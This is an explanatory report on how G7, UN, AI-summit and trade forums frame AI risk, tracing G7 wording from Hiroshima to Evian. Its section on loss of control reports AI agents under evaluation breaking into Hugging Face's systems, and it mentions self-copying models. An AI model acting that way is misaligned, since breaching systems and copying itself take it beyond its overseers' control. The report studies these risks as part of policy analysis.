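# How AI safety is framed on security and economic agendas

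## The forums, their documents and the risks they name

Since 2023, governments have negotiated many international texts on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) at meetings of the large industrial democracies, a new series of AI summits, the United Nations (UN), and bodies that normally deal with trade or defence. Some of these settings have a security agenda, in which officials discuss AI as a threat to states and people and ask how to defend against it. Others have an economic agenda of growth, trade, investment and access. Much of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale. It is an open question how far the choice of forum determines whether catastrophic risk appears in the final text.

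### Who meets where

The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union (EU) also takes part. Six of the seven first met in 1975 to discuss the economic troubles that followed the oil shock, and Canada joined a year later. The group has no charter or permanent staff. Its presidency rotates each year, and the government holding it sets the agenda. Digital matters have come to fill much of that agenda. Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that they made up 47 per cent of all the commitments leaders made at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, though the share fell at Evian, France, a year later. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session with the leaders at Evian, the first time AI company chiefs had done so. China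 is not a member, and Bitter regards its absence as the unanswered question about the group's legitimacy.

China is a member of the G20, along with India, Brazil, Russia and other large economies. Finance ministers and central bank governors founded the group in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and national leaders have attended its summits since 2008. Its members are now 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Its main purpose is still economic cooperation.

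All 193 UN member states have a vote in the General Assembly, which can discuss almost anything but can usually only make recommendations. In August 2025 the Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI and a yearly meeting of governments to discuss it, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to a UN briefing, the first Dialogue was scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The Security Council has fifteen members. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can veto a resolution. The UN Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, and its decisions can bind every member state. The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023.

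The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly wealthy democracies, founded in 1961 to promote growth and trade. It works through statistics, peer review and recommendations, and its 2019 AI principles were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The G7 often gives it technical work. The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, has more than 160 members and administers the rules of international trade. Its agreements are binding, unlike the OECD's recommendations, and members can bring complaints against one another for breaking them. AI comes up there mainly in connection with goods, services and data that cross borders.

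The AI summits have no charter or fixed membership, and each host chooses its own guests. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the safety of frontier AI, and invited China. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Later hosts changed the guest list and also the name, which went from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

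### How a declaration comes about

A declaration or communiqué is a public text that governments negotiate and issue together, usually at the end of a meeting. The host, or the country that holds the year's presidency, writes the first draft and sends it to the other capitals. Officials then go through it line by line. In the G7 and the G20, "sherpas", the leaders' personal representatives, do this work with the specialists under them. Delegations propose additions and cuts, and the drafters put square brackets around whatever remains in dispute. Ideally only a few brackets remain when the leaders arrive, and they or their ministers either settle those or drop the sentence.

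Outsiders sometimes help prepare the G7's texts. After the Evian summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, credited a wider "G7+" with coordinating the work on one of them from start to finish. In the same remarks, which the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has published, he said that the G7 leaders had adopted nine statements unanimously and that partner countries had backed many of them.

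Any participant can refuse to sign, and what happens then depends on the forum. The G7 and the G20 work by consensus, so one objector can force weaker wording or leave the host to publish a summary under its own name. The host of an AI summit can list only the governments willing to sign. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign in Paris in February 2025. France did not sign a call for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, which leaders from more than twenty countries issued on 21 September 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. In the General Assembly, a group of sponsors writes the draft and a majority can pass it over objections, although sponsors generally prefer a text that nobody opposes. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto.

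Refusing to sign has few legal consequences, since the text seldom binds even those who sign. Critics regularly point this out. When governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security in November 2026, the French group CeSIA objected that it lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

Officials still fight over single words because the wording gets reused. Diplomats repeat phrases from earlier meetings because a government that has accepted a phrase once has trouble objecting to it the next time. Experts borrow the phrases too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the Bletchley summit and involved more than 100 experts, quotes the Bletchley Declaration to explain its focus on risks at the frontier.

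Communiqués can also lead to administrative work, most clearly in the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which leaders launched in May 2023. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, records the steps. In October 2023 the G7 leaders issued a voluntary code of conduct, with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In March 2024 G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, asked the OECD for tools to monitor how organisations applied the code. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a reporting form that summer. The OECD opened the scheme in February 2025 and had published reports from 25 organisations by May 2026. The effect is real but modest. Reporting remains voluntary, and CAIDP argues that voluntary commitments cannot give people's rights the legal protection they need.

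A document's wording also determines who gets a task and what it covers. The Evian statement on economic growth, in the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada, directs finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. Interior and defence ministers would presumably have listed different risks. The General Assembly limited its scientific panel to the non-military domain, so the panel's annual reports do not cover autonomous weapons, even if its members consider them dangerous.

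### Misuse, loss of control and present harms

Official texts list many dangers, most of which fall into three groups. The definitions here follow Bengio and colleagues where they provide them.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. Weapons are the graver worry. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

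Loss of control covers situations in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues limited the term to systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that three conditions had occurred together in a real system for the first time: a goal at odds with what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel, which the General Assembly created and Yoshua Bengio co-chairs, defines loss of control more loosely, as a situation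 in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People halted the Hugging Face breach, so it does not meet the February definition. Whether it meets the panel's definition is less clear, because that depends on what counts as "reliably". The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

Present harms come from AI already in use, and include discrimination, disinformation, job loss and invasion of privacy. Bengio and colleagues do not group them under one heading, but place effects on jobs among "systemic risks", which arise when capable AI spreads through society and the economy. One study they cite found that writing jobs on an online labour platform fell by 2 per cent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent, in the months after ChatGPT's release. National studies from Denmark and the United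 States found no effect on overall employment, so the harm seems so far to fall on particular kinds of worker.

The 2026 edition leaves out some of the best-known present harms. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the January 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on emerging risks, and pointed to other assessments, including the UN panel's, for the broader concerns. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) contains a tally from the OECD's database of AI incidents, up to the end of August 2026, that includes harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets. Such databases are a poor guide to how common a harm is, because they collect reported cases and many victims of fraud or abuse are too embarrassed to report.

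The groups overlap. Fake sexual images of real people are misuse, because somebody makes them on purpose, and also a present harm. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said someone had made such images of them. Negotiators can therefore place the same problem under crime, women's rights or the safety of AI models, and the choice affects which officials deal with it.

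### Three meanings of "security"

The word "security" turns up in nearly all these texts, with at least three meanings that drafters do not always keep apart.

National security is a state's protection of its own people, territory and institutions, and each government judges for itself what that requires. On 12 June 2026, days before the Evian summit, the US government cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models. The company shut them down worldwide, and Bitter describes how the episode made other G7 members more worried about depending on American AI. The phrase also appears in documents about commerce, such as the G7 leaders' AI Adoption Roadmap of June 2025, a plan mainly about helping firms to use AI. The Roadmap lists "our national security" among the things that trustworthy AI should promote. The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for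 super intelligence supply chains* (2026) describes a November 2026 text on the supply chains behind advanced AI, in which the United States and nine partners went further and declared economic security fundamental to national security.

International peace and security, a term from the UN Charter, concerns relations among states, above all the prevention of war. The Charter leaves the Security Council to determine case by case what threatens it. A danger to one country's banks or power grid may be a grave matter of national security and still fall far short of threatening international peace. The scientific panel has nonetheless suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders.

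Engineers use "security" more narrowly to mean protecting AI systems from attack. An attacker might steal a model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training, which are enough to run a copy), tamper with its data or use deceptive inputs to get around its safeguards. The "security controls" in the Hiroshima code of conduct are meant to provide this kind of protection. The word "cybersecurity" covers both this and the defence of ordinary computer networks against attackers who use AI, which is a response to misuse.

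The breach at Hugging Face shows how easily different meanings of "security" are confused. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which is security in the engineering sense, but it also mentioned collective security, which is a diplomatic term. A government that had suffered the same breach on its own networks would very likely have called it a matter of national security. When a declaration promises "safe and secure AI", readers often cannot tell which meaning its signatories intended.

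### The main texts, May 2023 to November 2026

Numbers of endorsers are hard to compare. Hosts may keep a list open after the summit ends. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and international organisations for the New Delhi text, and Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) gives the Indian minister's breakdown of 86 countries and two organisations. By the second half of March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) put the total at 91. The Paris Call's signatories include companies. The full list is in the Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the host's version is Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Partner countries may support a G7 text without being members, as Egypt, Kenya and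 South Korea did with the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). Consensus in the General Assembly means that no state objected, which is weaker support than 193 signatures.

| Date | Text | Forum | Host or presidency | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué | G7 | Japan | 7 countries and the EU |
| September 2023 | New Delhi Leaders' Declaration | G20 | India | All members, by consensus |
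| 30 October 2023 | Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process | G7 | Japan | 7 countries and the EU |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | AI summit | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU |
| 21 March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 | UN General Assembly | UN, New York | Consensus |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | AI summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | 10 countries and the EU |
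| June 2024 | Apulia Leaders' Communiqué | G7 | Italy | 7 countries and the EU |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN General Assembly | UN, New York | Consensus |
| February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | AI summit | France, with India | About 60 countries and organisations |
| 17 June 2025 | Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity | G7 | Canada | 7 countries and the EU |
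| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | UN General Assembly | UN, New York | Consensus |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | AI summit | India | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 |
| 17 June 2026 | Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth | G7 | France | G7 leaders, with support from Egypt, Kenya and South Korea |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for stronger human oversight of advanced AI | Group of national leaders | None | Leaders from more than 20 countries |
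| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI safety and security | Meeting of governments and companies | France | 9 governments and 9 companies |
| 15 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity | Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology supply chains | United States | 10 countries |

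## Why a forum might change what counts as a risk

Scholars studied how the setting of a debate affects its outcome long before governments began to negotiate about AI. Their work spans communication research, security studies, American politics and international law, with examples including nuclear power, seeds and medicines. It suggests several ways the choice of forum could change which dangers a declaration names, and some reasons why a difference between forums might have another cause.

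### Framing

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) combines loose uses of the term from several disciplines into one definition. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, meaning easier to notice, understand or remember, while others recede. A complete frame has a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is American news about foreign affairs during the Cold War, in which journalists picked out civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended US support for the rebels' opponents.

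Officials could frame a new AI model differently depending on the forum. At a meeting of interior ministers, the problem might be that the model helps people build weapons, the cause terrorists and criminals, and the remedy stricter testing and limits on access. At a meeting of finance ministers, the problem might be that firms are adopting AI too slowly, the cause a lack of chips and skills, and the remedy government investment. Both accounts could be accurate, but the second leaves out weapons, even if nobody at the meeting denies the danger.

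Entman argues that what a text leaves out can guide an audience as much as what it includes, and he shows how wording matters with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent. When the experimenters described the same options by the number who would die, only 22 per cent chose it.

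Diplomats have instructions, expert advisers and weeks to read a draft, so they are unlikely to show an effect of that size. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, and that counting words is a poor way to find one, since a single prominent mention may outweigh many minor ones. The word "catastrophic" in a declaration therefore shows that negotiators accepted it, but not whether any minister became more worried.

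### Securitisation

Securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998), when scholars disagreed over whether security studies should cover only military matters or also the economy, society and the environment. They proposed treating security as a particular kind of politics that can occur in any of these areas.

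*Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, describes the process in several steps. A person or group with some standing, often a political leader, declares that something threatens the survival of a state, a people or something else the audience values. The speaker says the danger is urgent and requires extraordinary measures. The audience then accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, officials can take measures that would normally meet resistance. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call the opening claim a "securitising move" because it can fail. Success depends partly on the speaker's legitimacy and the circumstances.

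Wæver took the idea that words can act from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who gave the example of a sentence in a will that leaves a watch to a brother. On this view, a leader who calls something a security problem is claiming a special right to deal with it. The theory leaves open whether the danger is real. Wæver still generally thought such securitisation harmful, because emergencies leave less room for argument, and he preferred to bring issues back into ordinary politics.

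A forum could affect what counts as a risk because it determines the audience. Defence ministers may readily accept a claim about AI-designed weapons that trade officials regard as outside their business. For example, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) attributed early government rules on frontier AI to deep concern about national security, especially the fear that future systems would help people make cyber-weapons or biological weapons. Yet the rules Belfield describes, such as reporting large training runs and testing models, are fairly ordinary regulation.

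Scholars disagree about when an issue has been securitised, or turned into a security matter. Buzan and colleagues recognised securitisation only where speakers invoked a threat to survival, emergency action followed, and the actors broke the usual rules in ways that affected their relations with others. Floyd's *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* describes the objection that liberal democracies often address threats without exceptional measures. By Buzan and colleagues' test, a voluntary declaration on AI is at most a securitising move, or an attempt at securitisation, however alarming its language. The US order that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026 comes closer, since it compelled a company to act. Baele and Thomson report that some researchers look beyond speeches to practices such as setting up specialist agencies, which can turn an issue into a security matter without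 any dramatic announcement.

### Venues and overlapping rules

Political scientists who study the United States have looked more directly at where decisions happen. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for a well-known book on American policy, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) planned to follow eight issues through the twentieth century. In 1955 Americans were confident that nuclear power would make electricity almost free. Two decades later they were just as sure that it was dangerous. Pesticides were likewise first seen as a way to end malaria and later as a cause of cancer.

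Baumgartner and Jones argue that an industry and sympathetic officials build arrangements around a favourable picture of an issue, and that these can last for decades while outsiders pay little attention. Opponents break in by changing the picture and by taking the issue to another venue, meaning another body with authority to decide. Different venues can accept different definitions of the same issue at the same time. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* gives the example of tobacco, where much of the action came from new legal theories promoted by Mississippi's attorney general. The resulting settlement cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars.

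American venues can usually enforce their decisions, but most international forums cannot. International bodies also overlap, with none in charge of the rest. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor (2004) found at least five sets of rules on seeds, plants and their genes, including a convention on plant breeders' rights, agreements under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the Convention on Biological Diversity and the WTO's rules on intellectual property. They coined the term "regime complex" for such a collection of partly overlapping institutions with no agreed ranking.

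One of their findings bears closely on AI. The biodiversity convention and the WTO had broadly the same member countries, yet their rules diverged. Environment ministries dominated the biodiversity talks, which were also open to campaign groups, and the discussion focused on conserving plants and sharing the profits from them. Trade and finance ministers ran the WTO and treated property rights mainly as a way to encourage innovation. The memberships did not match exactly, since the United States never ratified the biodiversity convention. Still, many governments evidently supported different ideas in different forums, depending on which ministry they had sent.

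Governments can exploit differences between forums through forum shopping, which means choosing the international body most likely to give the result they want. A related strategy is regime shifting, in which governments or campaigners move rule-making from one body to another to revise or counter rules they dislike. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer made regime shifting central to the study of intellectual property. *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System* (Helfer, 2009) examines its effects on international and domestic politics.

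### How intellectual property became a trade issue

For much of the twentieth century, governments negotiated about patents, copyright and trademarks mainly at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), now a UN agency, and its predecessors. WIPO's older treaties left countries a good deal of freedom. Some developing countries, for example, granted no patents on medicines themselves, so that local firms could make cheap copies. Governments had no practical way to punish a country that broke the treaties. American drug, film and software companies wanted stricter rules, but developing countries had most of the votes at WIPO. In the early 1980s those countries pressed for looser patent obligations, and the talks ended in deadlock.

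The United States, with European and Japanese support, took intellectual property to the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that opened in 1986. Its officials argued that weak protection abroad distorted trade because copies displaced genuine exports. The move also changed how copying was framed. Delegates at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) could discuss cheap copying as a development issue, but trade officials treated it as lost sales, for which a common minimum standard was the natural remedy.

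The trade talks also allowed a bargain that WIPO's narrower subject did not. Developing countries wanted to sell more clothing and farm goods in rich markets, and the round was a single package, so a government that rejected the intellectual property rules risked losing the rest of the deal. Raustiala and Victor emphasise the size of the American market as well as this link between issues. The United States added pressure by threatening sanctions against particular countries during the negotiations.

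The result was the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), signed in 1994. It obliges WTO members to grant patents lasting at least 20 years from filing in almost every field of technology, including medicines, though poorer members received extra time to comply. A member that breaks the agreement may face a formal complaint and, eventually, trade retaliation. Yu (2022), in *The Second Transformation of the International Intellectual Property Regime*, argues that linking intellectual property to trade transformed the international system.

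The United States did not get everything it wanted. Negotiators could not agree about plants, so TRIPS lets members protect new varieties with either patents or an effective system of their own, and it postponed the dispute to a review four years later.

Developing countries responded by raising the subject in other forums. They had already added demands for a share of the profits from genetic resources to the 1992 biodiversity convention. After TRIPS, they and allied campaigners took their case to the FAO, the World Health Organization and the UN's human rights bodies. In a health forum, a patent on an AIDS drug counted as an obstacle to treatment. In 2001, WTO ministers meeting in Doha, Qatar, declared that TRIPS should not prevent members from protecting public health. The work in other forums may have contributed to this, but the AIDS epidemic and public anger at drug companies were pushing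 the same way, and their effects are hard to separate. Meanwhile, the United States and the EU sought stricter protection through bilateral and regional trade agreements.

Small states can shop for forums too, as this history shows. Strong states probably gain more from it, since they have the resources to negotiate in many places and large markets to open or close. The comparison with AI is limited because TRIPS is binding and members gave up something to obtain it. A government gives up little by signing a declaration on AI, so it might adopt each forum's vocabulary without changing any policy.

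### Five explanations for changes in AI texts

The explanation that follows most directly from this research is a forum's mandate, or official purpose, which affects which officials attend and which problems they feel entitled to discuss. If mandates matter, the same governments should name different risks in different forums in the same months. Trade officials would write about barriers and access, while defence ministers from the same countries would write about attacks and weapons. Each forum's language should also stay fairly stable when the host changes. Evidence against this explanation would include similar wording appearing in every forum at once, or a sharp change in one forum's language while its purpose stayed the same. The AI summits are a poor test because each host more or less writes the mandate.

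Hosts also choose the theme and write the first draft, so a text may simply reflect their priorities. If so, the language should change when the presidency passes to another country and should resemble the new host's national AI policy. A government that hosts two different forums should also produce similar texts in both, and very different texts would count against this explanation. India allows such a comparison because it held the G20 presidency in 2023 and hosted an AI summit in 2026. So does France, which hosted the Paris summit in February 2025 and the meeting that issued the Paris Call in November 2026, both under President Emmanuel Macron. A contrast between the French texts would rule out fixed French priorities as the cause, but those priorities could have changed between the two meetings.

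Elections in powerful states are another possible explanation. Britain changed government in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025, both between the Seoul and Paris summits. If elections explain the change, the language should shift soon after a new government takes office, in every forum where that government has influence, and much less where it has none. The explanation would be weaker if officials had begun to drop risk language before the elections, or if texts that neither country helped to write changed just as much. The 2025 Paris statement is ambiguous evidence. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it, so their consent cannot explain the final wording, but the drafters may have softened it earlier in the hope of winning them over.

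Diplomats may also have been responding to changes in AI itself. Models became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and incidents accumulated. If events and evidence drive the wording, forums with different purposes should change their language in the same direction at about the same time, and the words they add should fit what happened. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, for example, forums should have mentioned cyberattacks and loss of control more often, but not biological weapons. This explanation would be much weaker if risk language declined while evidence of risk grew, or if the wording changed before the event that supposedly caused it. The match need not be exact, because officials have to interpret each incident and can present a breach by AI agents to ministers as an ordinary hacking problem.

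The remaining explanation is the number of governments that must agree. Each of them can strike out a phrase, so larger groups should produce vaguer language on disputed risks, or long lists to which everyone has added something. In a body that can decide by majority, such as the General Assembly, fewer governments must agree than attend. A large and varied group that agreed on precise words about catastrophic risk would be evidence against the explanation, as would a small, like-minded group that left the subject out. The 28 countries at Bletchley, which included China, are an obvious case to examine.

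Raustiala and Victor suggest that deadlines matter as well. In the case they studied, broad negotiations with a public deadline usually reached agreement, but on wording vague enough to leave disputes unresolved. Specialised bodies could wait, and the FAO did little about one conflict until the main parties had settled it. A summit host who needs a declaration by the closing day also faces a public deadline, so vague wording may result from the deadline as much as from the number of participants.

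These factors can all change together, which makes simple comparisons between summits unreliable. Between Bletchley and Paris, the host and the governments in London and Washington changed, the number of endorsers roughly doubled, and fifteen months of new evidence about AI arrived. Almost any of the five explanations could therefore account for a difference between the two declarations.

### Whether governments choose forums to suit their views

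Governments may also already hold a view about AI and pick the forum where it will be welcome, which can make the forum seem to have shaped that view. *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* starts from the expectation that countries that mostly import goods protected by intellectual property rights, and prefer weak standards, will look for forums with little judicial enforcement, while exporters will prefer forums with strong enforcement. A researcher who compared only the resulting agreements would find strict rules in strict forums and might wrongly conclude that the forums had made their members strict.

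Baumgartner and Jones argue that political scientists too often treat institutions as fixed causes of policy, when policy disputes also create and reshape institutions. The AI summits fit this argument well. A British government worried about frontier AI started a safety summit, and later hosts with other interests renamed it.

Forums can still affect outcomes when governments choose the ones that suit them. The United States wanted stronger patents before 1986 and could not get them at WIPO. It got them in trade talks, with much the same preferences, because the bargaining conditions were different. Forum shopping is a stronger objection to the claim that forums change what governments believe, and to any count that treats AI declarations as if they were assigned to forums at random.

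Standing meetings that were not created for AI, such as the annual G7 and G20 summits, offer the best way to tell the effect of a forum from a change of opinion. Their members and order of hosts were largely settled in advance, so a government that attends did not choose the meeting to suit its views on AI. If its representatives name different dangers there than at a specialised meeting in the same months, the setting is a more likely cause than a change of opinion. The comparison is imperfect because the presidency still decides whether AI goes to finance ministers or to security officials, and a government that expects an unwelcome discussion may keep the subject off the agenda.

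The dates of documents can also help show whether a forum spread a phrase. If a government's own strategy used the phrase months before the summit, the government probably brought it there. If the phrase first appears in the negotiated text and later in the domestic policy of governments that had not used it before, the forum may have spread it. Guest governments are useful cases because they neither chose the host nor wrote the first draft. Successive drafts would be better evidence because they show what each delegation asked for and gave up, but governments rarely publish them.

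## How the G7's wording changed from Hiroshima to Evian

The G7 has issued texts on AI every year since 2023. Its membership has not changed in that time, so membership cannot explain changes in the wording. Its leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, Apulia in June 2024, Kananaskis in June 2025 and Evian in June 2026, and their digital ministers met between the summits.

### From copyright to weapons in five months

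AI took up little of the communiqué that the G7 leaders issued at Hiroshima on 20 May 2023. The preamble listed ten aims on which they were determined to work together, and AI governance came last, after migration.

The longer passage on AI is in the part about digital policy. The G7 leaders asked their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a working group to discuss generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) by the end of the year. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that France and Canada had promoted, would help. The leaders suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and other foreign manipulation of information, and responsible use. The passage then covers virtual worlds such as metaverses.

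More alarming warnings were already circulating. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in its coverage of the summit that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a US Senate panel that week that government intervention would be critical to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful models.

Over the summer, OECD staff reviewed the risks and opportunities that mattered most to G7 governments. The G7 digital ministers endorsed the resulting report when they met online on 7 September 2023. It listed the main concerns as transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. This list resembles the Hiroshima one because the OECD had started from the priorities in the leaders' communiqué. The ministers also published ten draft principles for companies. One was that developers should take safety measures and consider "societal risks" before releasing a system,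 but none mentioned weapons.

Less than eight weeks later, on 30 October, the leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a longer document that explains how to apply them, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The first of its eleven actions tells developers to test their systems before release and lists risks that deserve attention:

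- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for example where AI makes it easier for people outside governments to develop weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- risks to health and safety, including systems that can control physical equipment and interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
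- harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy
- threats to democratic values, including disinformation
- a chain reaction from a single event that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community.

The word "catastrophic" does not appear, although the last item comes close to it. Self-copying models are an example of what later texts call loss of control.

Most of the new language probably came from the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023, which described the weapons, cyber, physical-control and self-copying risks in almost the same words. The G7 drafters added nuclear weapons, threats to democracy and the chain reaction. Several of the September principles also follow the company commitments closely. Warnings about AI had also grown stronger. Ten days after the Hiroshima summit, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind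 and Anthropic signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The change may have more to do with the type of document than with who was involved, since a code for laboratories has to specify what engineers should test for, while a communiqué can refer simply to "risks". Neither a new host nor an election can explain it, because Japan held the presidency throughout these five months and the same seven national leaders were in office. The officials' usual subject did not prevent it either, since digital ministers had overseen a text about nuclear and biological weapons.

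In the statement that accompanied the Code, the G7 leaders wrote only of managing risks and protecting individuals, society and shared principles. They looked forward to the British summit, which produced the Bletchley Declaration two days later. The G7 Research Group called the binding language of the Hiroshima framework relatively weak and noted that governments had promised no money for safety research. By the end of the year, ministers had added principles for all AI actors, including users, and combined everything into what the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement* calls the Comprehensive Policy Framework.

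### Italy and Canada: jobs, small firms and growth

The Code's list of dangers fared badly in the texts that followed. The table covers only the passages on AI in each document.

| Danger in the Code | Apulia leaders, June 2024 | Kananaskis leaders, June 2025 | Paris ministers, May 2026 | Evian growth statement, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes, except nuclear | No |
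| Offensive cyber capability | No | No | Yes | Only through tasks for cyber experts |
| Control of physical systems | No | No | No | No |
| Models that copy themselves | No | No | No | No |
| Bias and breaches of privacy | Only as a general risk to human rights | Privacy, as a condition | Privacy, as a condition | No |
| Disinformation | No | No | Partly, as deceptive AI-generated content | No |
| Chain reaction | No | No | No | No |

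Italy took over the presidency in 2024 and wanted to focus on jobs and inequality while setting safeguards, according to Reuters' *G7 industry ministers agree to cooperate on AI, supply chains, presidency says* (2024). Industry and digital ministers met in Verona and Trento that March and opened the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024) with economic growth and industrial competitiveness. They also promised to carry the Hiroshima Process forward.

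The Apulia communiqué of June 2024 runs to 19,795 words in 26 sections, by the G7 Research Group's count. One section, placed between those on the environment and labour, covers AI together with science, technology and innovation. The G7 leaders promised a plan for AI in the world of work, help for small firms that want to adopt new technology, and a hub to support AI in developing countries. They also asked competition authorities to watch the AI industry. Despite the document's length, they acknowledged AI's risks only in general terms, with human rights as the main example. A separate section on cybersecurity discusses ransomware and attacks on energy systems without mentioning AI.

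The AI section still addressed security, but now in terms of how armed forces behave. The leaders encouraged more countries to endorse declarations on the responsible military use of AI. Pope Francis, who addressed the summit on AI, had gone further and called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

In Apulia, the leaders covered the Code's dangers mainly by referring to the Code. They welcomed work on a reporting framework for it and proposed a "brand" that participating organisations could use. A company that reports how it applies the Code still has to consider how it identifies risks, so work that depends on the list of dangers can continue even if a communiqué drops the list. In October the industry ministers discussed competitiveness in Rome, and the digital ministers discussed AI in public services at Cernobbio.

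Under Canada's presidency, the G7 leaders at Kananaskis did not sign the usual joint communiqué (Pique Newsmagazine, 2025) but issued short statements on separate subjects. AI now had its own statement, "AI for Prosperity", in which the leaders promised faster adoption of AI in government, a roadmap for small firms, exchanges of skilled workers and a plan for the energy that data centres need. The word "risks" occurs once, in a sentence about developing countries' fears of "disruption and exclusion" from the technological revolution, where the danger is having too little AI.

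At Apulia the leaders promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", the phrase used in the Hiroshima Process. At Kananaskis they made a small change, to "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI", and "safe" appeared only in the title of the 2024 plan on work. Ministers repeated the Kananaskis wording in Montréal that December and in Paris the following May.

The purpose of the Hiroshima Process also changed. In 2023, transparency reports were partly meant to show whether a model had dangerous capabilities. The Kananaskis roadmap presents the process as a way to reassure customers so that small firms feel confident using AI. In Montréal, under the heading "Artificial Intelligence for Growth", the G7 ministers valued the reporting framework for helping to build user trust and published a toolkit for small businesses. In Entman's terms, the remedy stayed the same, but the problem it was meant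 to solve changed from dangerous models to buyers' hesitation about AI.

### France: weapons in May, finance in June

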